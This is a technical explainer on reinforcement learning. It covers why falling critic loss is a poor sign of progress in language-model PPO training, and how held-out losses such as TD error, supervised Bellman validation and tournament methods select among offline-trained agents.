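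Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy. One objective pushed entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but its models still finished with 61 and 71 percent on MATH500. The larger model's best score was 77.2 percent. Each objective had only one run at each model size, so small differences between objectives may be due to chance. Cui and colleagues' formula may still describe a run without intervention, but these results are evidence against using entropy to compare runs with different objectives.

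Average entropy also covers both correct and wrong answers. Suppose it is 0.2 for correct answers and 0.6 for wrong ones. If the success rate on a prompt rises from 25 to 75 percent, average entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.3, even if neither kind of answer becomes less varied. In all 12 comparisons that Yu and colleagues show, entropy was higher for wrong answers. A fall in the average can therefore come from fewer errors, but it can also mean that the model has stopped using some valid ways to solve a problem.

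In one of their runs, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps. Answers grew to the maximum length, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. Around the time of the collapse, most updates had no differences in reward within a group. The advantages were therefore zero, just as they are when every answer is correct, and the model had no signal to help it recover.

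## Is a falling critic loss a sign of progress in language-model training?

A falling critic loss isn't reliable evidence of progress. The loss depends on both the critic's accuracy and how predictable the outcomes are, so it can fall while the critic gets no better at telling good reasoning steps from bad ones. It can also rise while the policy improves.

### What the critic learns to predict

When developers train a language model on mathematics problems, each token is an action, and the state is the *prefix*, meaning the prompt plus the answer so far. The only reward comes at the end and is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers usually don't discount this reward, so the true value of a prefix is the probability that the current policy will reach a correct answer from there. The critic, typically a second language model that outputs a single number, estimates this probability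 at every token.

A token's true advantage is the change it makes to the model's probability of success. If that probability is 60 percent before a token and 90 percent after it, the token's advantage is 0.3. The training data contain only the final reward $R$, not these probabilities, so the standard setup uses $R$ as the target at every token of the answer. The critic loss is then the average of $(V(s_t)-R)^2$.

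### Outcome variance in the critic loss

Suppose a prefix has a true value of $q$ and the critic's estimate is $v$. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(v-R)^2\right] = q(1-q) + (v-q)^2$$

The first term is the variance of the outcome, and the second is the squared value error. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, prove the same split for the average over all prefixes. The outcome variance doesn't depend on the critic's estimates, unlike the variance in the squared TD loss, but it does depend on the policy, so it changes during training.

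Consider a critic that ignores the prefix and always predicts the policy's overall success rate $p$. Its loss is $p(1-p)$:

| Success rate | Loss of the constant critic |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |

The loss rises as the policy's success rate improves from 10 to 50 percent, then falls as the rate climbs from 50 to 90 percent. The critic can't tell a good step from a bad one at any point. A perfect critic can have a higher loss than this one. If half of all prefixes have a true value of 0.3 and half have a true value of 0.7, perfect predictions have a loss of 0.21.

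The loss is more informative when two critics predict the outcomes of the same answers. As in ordinary regression, the variance of the outcomes then adds the same amount to both expected losses, so the critic with the lower expected loss is more accurate.

Developers can compare different points in training using explained variance, which is $1-\mathrm{Var}(R-V)/\mathrm{Var}(R)$. It is 0 for the constant critic at every success rate. According to *EVPO* (2026), its sign reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a computer terminal, explains that when explained variance is below zero, subtracting the critic's estimates adds noise to the advantages instead of removing it. In test runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times that of the policy increased explained variance from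 −39 to +0.11.

A critic can have high explained variance just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. A critic that predicts each problem's correct success rate at every token has a loss of 0.09 and an explained variance of 0.64. Its predictions contain no information about which steps helped, because they stay the same throughout an answer.

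### Checking critics against repeated continuations

Ilyas and colleagues had already found in simulated robots that critic loss can be low while value estimates are inaccurate. On Walker2d, value networks predicted their training targets well, even on held-out data, but missed the true values by about 50 percent. The targets came partly from the previous network's estimates, as in fitted Q-evaluation.

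A critic's predictions are easier to check for language models than for most agents because researchers can restart generation from any prefix. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. They used Monte Carlo values from 256 continuations of each reasoning step as the reference, which has a standard error of at most about 0.03. They counted the critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference, and its accuracy rose gradually to 65 percent.

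They also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance, even though explained variance in their PPO runs was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally indicate a well-trained critic. The best step was hard to identify because most steps barely changed the chance of success. But it was possible, since averaging the outcomes of just nine continuations from each step identified the best one much more often.

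In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared a critic with the average reward of all answers to the same problem, which GRPO uses as its baseline. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained a critic on its saved answers, and tested both on about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 mathematics problems. On problems new to the critic, its mean absolute error was 0.161, against 0.164 for the group average. Training on the same problems lowered the critic's error to 0.152, but its predictions still clustered tightly around the group average.

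Each reference value in this benchmark came from only 20 continuations. For a prefix with a true value of 0.5, the reference is off by about 0.09 on average, so part of the measured error is noise in the references. But that noise can't explain why the critic's predictions were so close to the group average.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that a critic's predictions hardly moved within an answer, although the true values, estimated from 128 to 256 continuations per prefix, often changed sharply. They call this failure *value flattening*. As training went on, the critic got better at predicting which answers would be correct, but its predictions varied less within each answer. Better predictions of whole answers can lower the loss even as the critic becomes less useful for judging individual steps. The researchers saw the same flattening in a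 simulated maze, and it got worse as the maze grew.

The critic also often predicts changes in the wrong direction. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that moves from a correct statement about $\sin^2 x$ to the false claim that $x = 0$ is the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.99 at that point, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.04.

To measure how often the critic gets the direction of a change in value wrong, the researchers took five checkpoints from the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. At each checkpoint, the model wrote 512 answers, and the researchers estimated the value at nine points in each answer from 128 continuations. The critic predicted the direction of change between neighboring points correctly 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 percent at the last. In the standard setup, a token's estimated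 advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, so the difference between the advantages at two points equals the predicted change in value between them. When the critic gets the direction wrong, the wrong point therefore gets more credit.

Sampling noise would push any critic's measured accuracy toward 50 percent. In a separate test with a fixed policy, Wang and colleagues counted only changes larger than one standard error, but a standard critic still scored 51.2 percent.

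A critic whose average accuracy is near chance can still make some useful predictions. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a critic correctly ordered 57 percent of pairs of candidate actions, but 71 percent in the quarter of pairs where its two estimates differed most. The researchers ran up to four candidate actions for one step each in copies of the environment and chose the one whose next state had the highest estimated value. This raised the success rate from 54.4 percent for a single sampled action to 70.4 percent without changing the policy.

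### Why the predictions flatten

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the use of one target for the whole answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, let $v_t$ be the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average prediction. Each error can be split into two parts:

$$v_t - R = (\bar v - R) + (v_t - \bar v)$$

Squaring this gives a cross term, $2(\bar v - R)(v_t - \bar v)$. It disappears in the average because the deviations from $\bar v$ sum to zero. What remains is

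$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2 = \underbrace{(\bar v-R)^2}_{\text{fit of the average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2}_{\text{variance penalty}}$$

On a single answer, the loss penalizes variation in the critic's predictions around their average, even when that variation is correct. Suppose a wrong answer, with reward 0, has three prefixes with true values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. Predicting these values gives a mean squared error of $0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42$, where 0.36 is the square of the average prediction and 0.06 is the variance. Predicting 0.6 throughout gives only 0.36.

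Wang and colleagues prove that the true values still minimize the expected loss, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a prompt has a value of 0.6, and the first step is equally likely to raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3. Before the step, predicting the true value of 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.24. After the step, still predicting 0.6 gives the same expected loss, while predicting the true values reduces it to 0.15.

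Both kinds of answer start from the same prompt, which can have only one prediction. The critic therefore cannot lower the loss further by predicting 0.75 at both points for answers with the good step and 0.45 at both points for answers with the bad step. So the variance penalty does no harm when there are enough answers from each prefix.

The problem must come from how the critic learns from limited data. A model rarely writes the same long prefix twice, so the critic usually gets only one outcome for each. A critic that memorized these outcomes would reach zero training loss by predicting 1 throughout every correct training answer and 0 throughout every wrong one.

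To learn anything more, the critic has to generalize from similar prefixes, and the most similar ones come from the same answer, where consecutive prefixes differ by a single token. Li and colleagues found that the critic's internal representations and gradients were very similar for neighboring prefixes and less so for distant ones. One outcome can therefore produce thousands of nearly identical updates that move neighboring predictions in the same direction.

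*EasyPPO* (2026) reports that, with limited data, problems with noisy outcomes can also dominate the critic's updates. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the outcome is 0.5 for a problem the policy solves half the time and about 0.22 for one it solves 95 percent of the time. The paper's remedy includes dividing each problem's critic loss by this standard deviation, which also changes what the logged loss measures.

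### Repairing the critic

Li and colleagues applied the critic loss at only three points in each answer, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through, plus a fourth near the end of long answers. This reduced the squared error in the pattern of values within answers by 36, 11 and 21 percent at the three points. Most of the benefit to the policy disappeared when they used 16 or 64 points.

It is less clear why the method works. With three points chosen at random, the policy's average score was 36.6 percent, slightly below standard PPO's 37.6 percent. Three random points in a long answer are usually far apart, so if having fewer, more distant points were enough, random placement should have helped too.

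**Cumulative predictions.** Wang and colleagues build the critic around an identity from probability theory. Write $\operatorname{logit} V = \ln\frac{V}{1-V}$ for the log-odds of success. After the policy writes token $a_t$,

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) = \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) + \ln\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

If the chance of success is 50 percent and the next token is nine times as common in correct answers as in incorrect ones, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, and the chance of success rises to 90 percent. The new critic produces one adjustment per token, adds up the adjustments so far and converts the sum to a probability. Each adjustment affects every later prediction, so neighboring tokens no longer receive identical training signals.

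With a fixed policy, this raised the accuracy of the predicted direction only from 50.7 to 52.7 percent. When the policy and critic trained together, accuracy was 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points higher than with standard PPO at the last four checkpoints. These improvements are small compared with the policy's gains of 7.0 and 8.4 points on mathematics tests, so better tracking of individual steps may not be the main cause of those gains.

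Keeping predictions between 0 and 1 may also have helped. A standard critic can predict 1.1 for a prefix of a correct answer, which gives the next token a negative advantage. Wang and colleagues tested a critic with bounded outputs and a cross-entropy loss but no cumulative sum, and it improved on standard PPO, though by less than the full method.

A critic's loss can be lower because the critic has more information. Liang and colleagues gave the critic other labeled answers to the same problem, normally one correct and one incorrect. The policy writes its answers independently, so these extra answers don't change a prefix's true value, but they can make it easier to estimate. Near the end of answers, this critic's mean squared value error was about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for a standard critic.

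The correlation between predicted and measured changes in value rose from near zero to about 0.2 for the two types of reasoning step that made up around 90 percent of the total. The standard critic for this 8-billion-parameter model had near-zero correlations, yet its explained variance was 0.56. Removing the labels erased most of the policy's gains.

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with Monte Carlo estimates, which average the outcomes of nine continuations from each reasoning step, so their method has no critic loss. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as in standard PPO for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one. Even so, the smaller model matched standard PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time, and the larger model did so in about two thirds.

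### What better values do for the policy

The table shows average accuracy on mathematics tests, in percent, for the three methods that keep a critic. Each study tested one model with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

| Change to the critic | Model size | Standard PPO | GRPO (no critic) | Changed critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer training positions | 4B | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| | 8B | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
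| Cumulative predictions | 4B | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| | 8B | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Other answers as context | 4B | 43.5 | 45.2 | 50.3 |
| | 8B | 47.9 | 48.3 | 51.6 |

All three changes improved the policy, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. The first two studies started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used the same seven tests, but their training problems differed. Standard PPO scored 48.5 percent in one and 37.5 percent in the other. This 11-point difference is larger than the gain from either study's change. In the study with the lower baseline, the cumulative critic reached 45.9 percent, which is still below standard PPO's score in the other study.

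More accurate value estimates can also bring only modest gains. Chen and colleagues estimated the value of a partial answer by averaging the rewards of other answers, giving more weight to those with similar internal representations. On general mathematics problems, the mean absolute error was 0.145, compared with 0.187 for a PPO critic. Adding the method to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, changed average test scores by between −0.4 and +2.3 points.

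### Learning with a poor critic or none

In the table, standard PPO and GRPO are never more than 1.7 points apart, so the usual critic made little difference. The policies still learned a lot. In Wang and colleagues' study, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 23.1 to 37.5 percent even though its critic predicted the direction of change no better than chance.

This is possible because subtracting an estimate of a prefix's value, accurate or not, leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. If a critic predicts 0.6 everywhere for the earlier prompt with a value of 0.6, every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of $+0.4$, and every token in a wrong answer gets $-0.6$. The good first step leads to a correct answer 90 percent of the time, so its average advantage is $0.9 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. The bad step's average is $-0.3$, and both averages match the true advantages.

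The flat critic adds noise at later tokens. After the good step, every token gets an average credit of 0.3, even if it doesn't affect the outcome. Over many answers, this credit has no effect because all the alternatives at that point get the same bonus. Li and colleagues point out that the bonuses may not cancel in a finite batch, and that errors in the critic's values can also change which updates PPO clips. These errors can also bias the gradient if the advantages rely on the critic's later estimates as well as the final reward.

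Large batches reduce this noise without a better critic. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that methods without a critic have become the default for language models. These methods save the memory a second full-sized model would need. Wei and colleagues found that GRPO needs larger batches to catch up with PPO when tasks are longer or more complex.

An inaccurate critic can still be much better than no baseline. In Ilyas and colleagues' robot experiments, the critics reduced gradient noise much less than the true values would have, but agents trained with them earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without a baseline. In language models, the method in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) matched or beat a group-based method while using only one answer per prompt. It limits the critic's predictions to the range of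 possible rewards and trains the critic on observed returns.

In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) rely on the critic even more heavily, updating the policy before an answer is complete. They do this only on problems where the critic is already accurate enough, and they assign credit to chunks of 10,000 tokens instead of single tokens.

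## Can a held-out loss pick the best of several trained agents?

A held-out loss can pick a good agent, but only under conditions that developers often can't check. The loss must estimate Bellman error without the variance from random transitions, the data must cover what the candidates would do, and at least one candidate must have a small error. Squared TD error on held-out transitions is the easiest loss to compute, but it has a poor record of picking good agents.

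The question matters most when developers can't try their agents out. A hospital might use old records to train 50 treatment policies with different settings or training times, but it can't test all 50 on patients. A robotics company has a similar problem if each test takes hours or could break the robot.

### Choosing a policy or a value estimate

Developers may want to choose a policy to deploy, or they may have one fixed policy and want the value estimate that best predicts its return. To choose a policy, they only need estimates that rank the policies correctly. Suppose two policies have true returns of 50 and 60, and their estimated returns are 150 and 160. Both estimates are 100 too high, but the better policy still has the higher one. If the hospital's current treatment has a return of 70, though, developers relying on these estimates would wrongly conclude that both policies are better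 than the current treatment.

The usual way to choose a policy is to estimate each candidate's return from the logged data and pick the candidate with the highest estimate. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) can supply the estimates, but someone has to choose its network size, learning rate and training time too. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem because if FQE is used to tune the training algorithm, something else has to be used to tune FQE.

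### Early tests of TD error

*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether TD error on a validation set predicts return. The experiments covered 1,000 random value functions on a small decision tree, 175 checkpoints trained on the Atari game Pong, hundreds of policies for a simulated robot arm that grasps objects, and 15 models on a real arm. A rank correlation of 1 or −1 between TD error and return would mean that sorting the agents by TD error puts them in exact order of return, either ascending or descending.

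| Task | Share of variation in return explained by TD error | Rank correlation, TD error | Rank correlation, SoftOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| Pong | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0.75 |
| Simulated grasping, training objects | 0.02 | −0.37 | 0.76 |
| Simulated grasping, new objects | 0.10 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| Real grasping | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

The correlation for TD error changed sign between the simulated and the real arm, so a rule for choosing models by TD error that helped on one would have hurt on the other. The real test included only 15 models, so the change of sign could be due to chance.

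Irpan and colleagues proposed an alternative called SoftOPC, which is the average estimated value over steps from successful episodes minus the average over all steps. It compares values with each other instead of with a target, so adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change the score. It only works for tasks that end in success or failure.

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies on each of their simulated control tasks and found that TD error ranked them "quite poorly". They suggest that TD error reflects the critic's quality more than the policy's. However, they averaged the signed TD error over the logged data, so positive and negative errors could cancel. They therefore didn't directly test a held-out squared loss.

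Estimating returns worked much better. Paine and colleagues used FQE to train a new critic for each policy and ranked the policies by their estimated value in the starting states. For two algorithms that keep the policy close to the logged behavior, the rank correlation with true return was above 0.9 on most tasks. The correlation was quite low on simulated humanoid tasks for D4PG, which maximizes its critic without that constraint. D4PG's own critics could make its policies look the best when they were the worst.

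Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that fitted Q evaluation (FQE) gave the most accurate ranking of policies for treating simulated sepsis patients. This held when they varied the sample size and the policy used to collect the data.

### When Bellman error selects well

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, write that poor results led many researchers to give up on using Bellman error to choose among trained agents. They offer several explanations. Earlier studies may have estimated the Bellman error badly, the data may have lacked variety, or every candidate may have had too large an error.

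They illustrate the last problem with a four-state process and 30 candidate value functions. Among the candidates with high Bellman errors, the one with the lowest error had a return of 0.185, while the highest return in that group was 0.953. When the set also included candidates with low Bellman errors, the candidates with the lowest errors all had returns close to the best possible.

Their theory explains why the error has to be so small. Let $\epsilon$ be the estimated root-mean-square Bellman error, $\delta$ the largest possible mistake in that estimate, and $\psi$ the share of the data that comes from the rarest state-action pair. Then

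$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{2(\epsilon+\delta)}{\psi(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\psi = 0.01$. If $\epsilon+\delta$ is 0.001, the bound is 20, which rules out no policies because returns can't exceed 10. Reducing $\epsilon+\delta$ to 0.0001 lowers the bound to 2, which rules out the worst policies.

To estimate the Bellman error, Zitovsky and colleagues use a procedure they call *Supervised Bellman Validation* (SBV):

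1. Put 80 percent of the recorded trajectories in a training set and 20 percent in a validation set.
2. Train every candidate on the training set.
3. For each candidate $Q$, train a second network on the same set to predict the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ from the current state and action.
4. On the validation set, average the squared difference between the candidate and the second network's prediction.

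Like the function $g$ in the correction by Antos and colleagues, the second network averages out the randomness in the next state. The candidate is frozen in step 3, so the second network's targets don't move, and developers can tune it by its held-out squared error, as in supervised learning. FQE has no such test, and its settings can matter a lot. In a simulated bicycle-balancing task, the three policies that FQE ranked highest had an average score of 0.24 with one setting and 0.88 with another, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simulated mobile-health task, the averages were 0 and 0.98.

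Squared TD error selected agents well on the bicycle task, which has little randomness. It did much worse on the noisier health task, while SBV did well on both.

The largest test used logged data from four Atari games, with 10 million training transitions and 2.5 million validation transitions per dataset. The candidates were up to 100 checkpoints from deep Q-learning. The table shows the average return of the five checkpoints that each method ranked highest, scaled so that 0 percent is the worst possible five and 100 percent is the best.

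| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBV | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Held-out squared TD error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| FQE | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

Squared TD error was better than importance sampling on all four games and better than FQE on three. However, the FQE figures come from one dataset per game, while the others are averages over three datasets. FQE also did better at choosing when to stop training a network than at choosing between a shallow and a deep one.

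SBV chose checkpoints much worse than the best one when the only candidates were the shallow networks, all of which had large Bellman errors. It also took almost a week per Atari dataset on six high-end GPUs, and it can't currently tune actor-critic or policy-gradient algorithms.

### Held-out error on shared targets

A held-out loss is easier to interpret if every candidate predicts the same targets. Zitovsky and colleagues trained four network designs to predict targets computed from a single frozen value function on Seaquest. They also used each design as the value network in deep Q-learning.

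| Network design | Held-out squared error | Return as a value network |
|---|---|---|
| Original deep Q-learning network | 0.097 | 7,169 |
| IMPALA-deep | 0.089 | 8,691 |
| Moderately deep | 0.079 | 18,337 |
| Deep | 0.065 | 22,573 |

The designs rank in the same order in both columns. As in ordinary regression, noise in the targets doesn't distort the comparison. But the test covers only four designs on one game, and a design that predicts targets well can still produce a bad agent if training goes wrong.

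*Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) uses shared targets to choose the size of a model. Its method, ModBE, starts with the smallest of a series of model classes, each containing the one before, and tests whether a larger class fits the same targets better by more than chance would explain. If so, it discards the smaller class.

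The regret then shrinks at about the same rate as if someone had known in advance the smallest class that is Bellman complete, meaning it can represent all its own targets. The guarantee requires data that cover every policy the agent could follow. Lee and colleagues also cite a proof that no offline method can always do as well as someone who knows the best class.

### Held-out TD error during online training

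TD error has a better record as a sign of overfitting in agents that still collect their own data. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (2023), Qiyang Li, Aviral Kumar and colleagues studied agents that make many updates for each new step of experience. They identified high TD error on held-out transitions as the main cause of poor performance. They also found that using held-out TD error to choose between forms of regularization during training worked well on simulated control tasks.

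*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Preston Fu, Oleh Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) examined how to divide computing power between larger networks and more updates. With small networks, increasing the batch size quickly made the value estimates less accurate, a problem the paper calls *TD-overfitting*. Large networks didn't have this problem, so they could benefit from larger batches.

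These findings are compatible with the negative ones because the comparisons are much narrower. They involve variants of one algorithm on the same task, with fresh data from the agent's own behavior. Fujimoto and colleagues also found that Bellman error correlated with value error more reliably under such conditions than on data from another policy, which is usually all an offline developer has. Many simulated control tasks are also deterministic, which removes most or all of the variance term.

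Developers who train agents online can check whether a lower held-out TD error led to a higher return, but a hospital with only old records can't.

### Tournaments between value estimates

Training a second network for every candidate takes a lot of compute. Tournament methods, which choose a value estimate for one fixed policy $\pi$, instead use the candidates to test each other.

An early version, BVFT, compares candidates in pairs. For each pair, it groups the states and actions to which both candidates assign similar values, then measures Bellman error after averaging within each group. A candidate's score is its largest error across all its pairs. According to Liu and colleagues, halving the error in the estimated return takes about 16 times as much data with BVFT and 4 times as much with their own method. In their experiments, BVFT mostly gave the same results as squared TD error, possibly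 because there were too few transitions to form useful groups, since averaging has no effect in a group with only one transition.

**LSTD-Tournament.** Liu and colleagues multiply each candidate's TD error by the values of every candidate in turn. With $\delta_i$ for the TD error of candidate $Q_i$, the score is

$$\max_k \left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_k(s,a)\,\delta_i\big]\right|$$

and the lowest score wins. As noted earlier, multiplying the TD error instead of squaring it avoids the variance term, so the true value function would score 0 with unlimited data.

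In the earlier example with states $s$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, the wrong estimates had a lower squared TD loss than the true ones, but they lose in the tournament. They are 0.45 too high in $s_1$ and 0.45 too low in $s_2$. Multiplying these errors by the true values, 0 and 2, and averaging gives −0.45, so the wrong estimates score 0.45, while the true estimates score 0.

The method's guarantee assumes that one candidate is exactly right and that the data are sufficient to distinguish it from each of the others. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the guarantee can become very weak when two candidates are nearly identical, which is common when developers try similar settings.

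**Pairwise Bellman validation.** In October 2026, van der Laan and colleagues proposed using the differences between candidates as multipliers. The reason comes from the earlier formula for the Bellman error, $\epsilon = \Delta - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta']$, where $\Delta$ is the value error now and $\Delta'$ is the value error at the next step. Multiplying by $\Delta$ and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\,\epsilon] = \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\,\Delta']$$

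On data from the policy's own long-run behavior, this is at least $1-\gamma$ times the mean squared value error, so it can be zero only if the value error is zero.

Nobody knows $\Delta$, but if candidate $Q_j$ is exactly right, then $Q_i - Q_j$ equals the value error of $Q_i$. Since nobody knows which candidate is right either, the method tries them all. With $h = Q_i - Q_j$ and $h'$ for the same difference at the next step, the score is

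$$\max_j\left\{\left|\,\mathbb{E}[h\,\delta_i]\right| - \tfrac14\left|\,\mathbb{E}[h\,(h-\gamma h')]\right|\right\}$$

The second term is a penalty, needed when no candidate is exactly right. Without it, a wildly wrong opponent could give even the best candidate a bad score, because the first term grows with the size of $h$. The penalty grows with the square of that size, which limits how much a large $h$ can worsen the score.

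In the same example, the difference between the wrong and true estimates is 0.45 in $s_1$ and −0.45 in $s_2$. The first term is 0.20, which equals the squared value error, and the penalty is 0.05. The wrong estimates therefore score 0.15, while the true ones score 0.

When the data come from another policy, the method needs an additional assumption, called *coercivity*, which keeps $\mathbb{E}[\Delta\,\epsilon]$ from vanishing while the value error is large. The earlier model with estimates $w$ and $2w$ shows how it can fail. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bellman errors are $-0.8w$ in the first state and $0.2w$ in the second. If the second state is twice as common in the data, then

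$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\,\epsilon] = \tfrac13(w)(-0.8w) + \tfrac23(2w)(0.2w) = 0$$

Every candidate scores 0, so the method can't distinguish the correct weight of 0 from a weight of 1,000. Selecting by squared TD error would give the correct weight here because the transitions are deterministic.

A second version of the method removes this assumption by reweighting the data to match how often the policy visits each state. In the example, the policy's discounted occupancy is 0.1 for the first state and 0.9 for the second, so the average becomes $0.28w^2$ instead of 0. But the weights are estimates, and inaccurate weights can lead the method to select a worse agent.

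### Results on Hopper and DeepOPE

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from the simulated robot Hopper. They created versions with different gravity or amounts of random noise, treated one version as the real environment, and took one candidate value function from each version. Van der Laan and colleagues used this benchmark and another based on DeepOPE, a collection of target policies for simulated robots. For DeepOPE, they trained 60 FQE candidates in each of 220 settings.

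The table gives the average absolute error in the policy's estimated return, using 3,200 validation transitions. The Hopper errors are in units of return, and the DeepOPE errors are fractions of the difference between the worst and best policies' returns.

| Selection method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Pairwise validation, reweighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
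| LSTD-Tournament, as defined above | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

All the tournament methods did better than squared TD error. Pairwise validation had a clear advantage on Hopper, but the tournament methods were nearly tied on DeepOPE. Poor coverage roughly tripled the error of pairwise validation, an increase larger than the difference between the tournament methods.

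The DeepOPE errors are large in absolute terms. An error of 0.6 is more than half the gap between the worst and best policies, so such an estimate would often be useless for deciding whether to deploy a policy. Some of the error may come from the candidates, since no selection method can do better than the best of the 60.

Liu and colleagues also tested how the similarity of the candidates affects selection. The errors were largest when the candidates differed moderately, because a wrong choice does little harm when they are almost identical, and the best one is easy to identify when they are very different.

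### Does low correlation make a criterion useless?

Liu and colleagues accept Fujimoto and colleagues' finding that Bellman error correlates poorly with value error, but they don't think it rules out selection methods based on the Bellman equation. They argue that poor results often come from gaps in the data, which make the task hard for every method, and that there is no clear alternative. They think the goal should be to reduce the error in the estimated return, not to raise the correlation.

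A loss can pick the best agent even if its rank correlation with performance is low. Suppose the best of ten agents has the lowest loss, but the loss ranks the other nine in random order. The rank correlation then averages only 0.27.

Gaps in the data can't explain all of the negative results, though, because Fujimoto and colleagues found that neighboring value errors canceled even on a complete trajectory. Using the differences between pairs of value estimates can help with this cancellation. In an earlier example, a constant overestimate of 100 and random errors of 1 had the same average absolute Bellman error at a discount factor of 0.99. If the tournament includes the true values, multiplying each estimate's Bellman error by its difference from them gives $100 \times 1 = 100$ for the constant overestimate and an average of 1 for the random errors. The criterion then ranks the two correctly,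 but it may not if the tournament has no accurate opponent.

### Bellman calibration

A less demanding option is the calibration check described earlier, which compares average predictions and targets within groups of states with similar predicted values. *Bellman Calibration for $V$-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* estimates the calibration error by combining each transition's target with an average computed from other transitions with similar predicted values. Those transitions replace a second draw from the same state, so the method doesn't need a simulator.

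The true value function always passes this test, but a useless one can pass too. Suppose states $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equally common and have true values of 0 and 2, and a candidate predicts 1 for both. The average target for the group is also 1, so the calibration error is 0, even though each estimate is off by 1. A low calibration error therefore isn't enough to choose the best candidate.

The paper makes this precise with a bound:

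$$\text{value error} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}\big)$$

$C$ measures how well the data cover the policy's behavior. The *refinement error* is the error that would remain after replacing each predicted value with the best single number for its group. It is 1 in the example because no single number can be right for both states.

Developers can repair calibration error without retraining the network. They compute Bellman targets, fit a function that predicts those targets from the network's original prediction alone, and repeat with the new values. A network that overestimates every state by 100 still contains all the information needed for accurate values, so enough rounds can remove the overestimate. This helps when developers compare policies by their predicted returns, because a policy whose critic overestimates returns would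 otherwise look too good.

### Learned models of the environment

Some agents plan using a *dynamics model*, which is trained to predict the next state. Developers can test this model on held-out transitions, as in ordinary supervised learning, because the correct next state doesn't depend on the model. But better predictions don't always lead to better behavior, a problem that *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) calls *objective mismatch*.

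"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compared the likelihood that models assigned to recorded transitions with the reward a planner earned using those models. It tested 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for HalfCheetah. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when the transitions came from expert behavior, but there was no clear trend when they came from the whole range of possible states, most of which a good agent would never visit.

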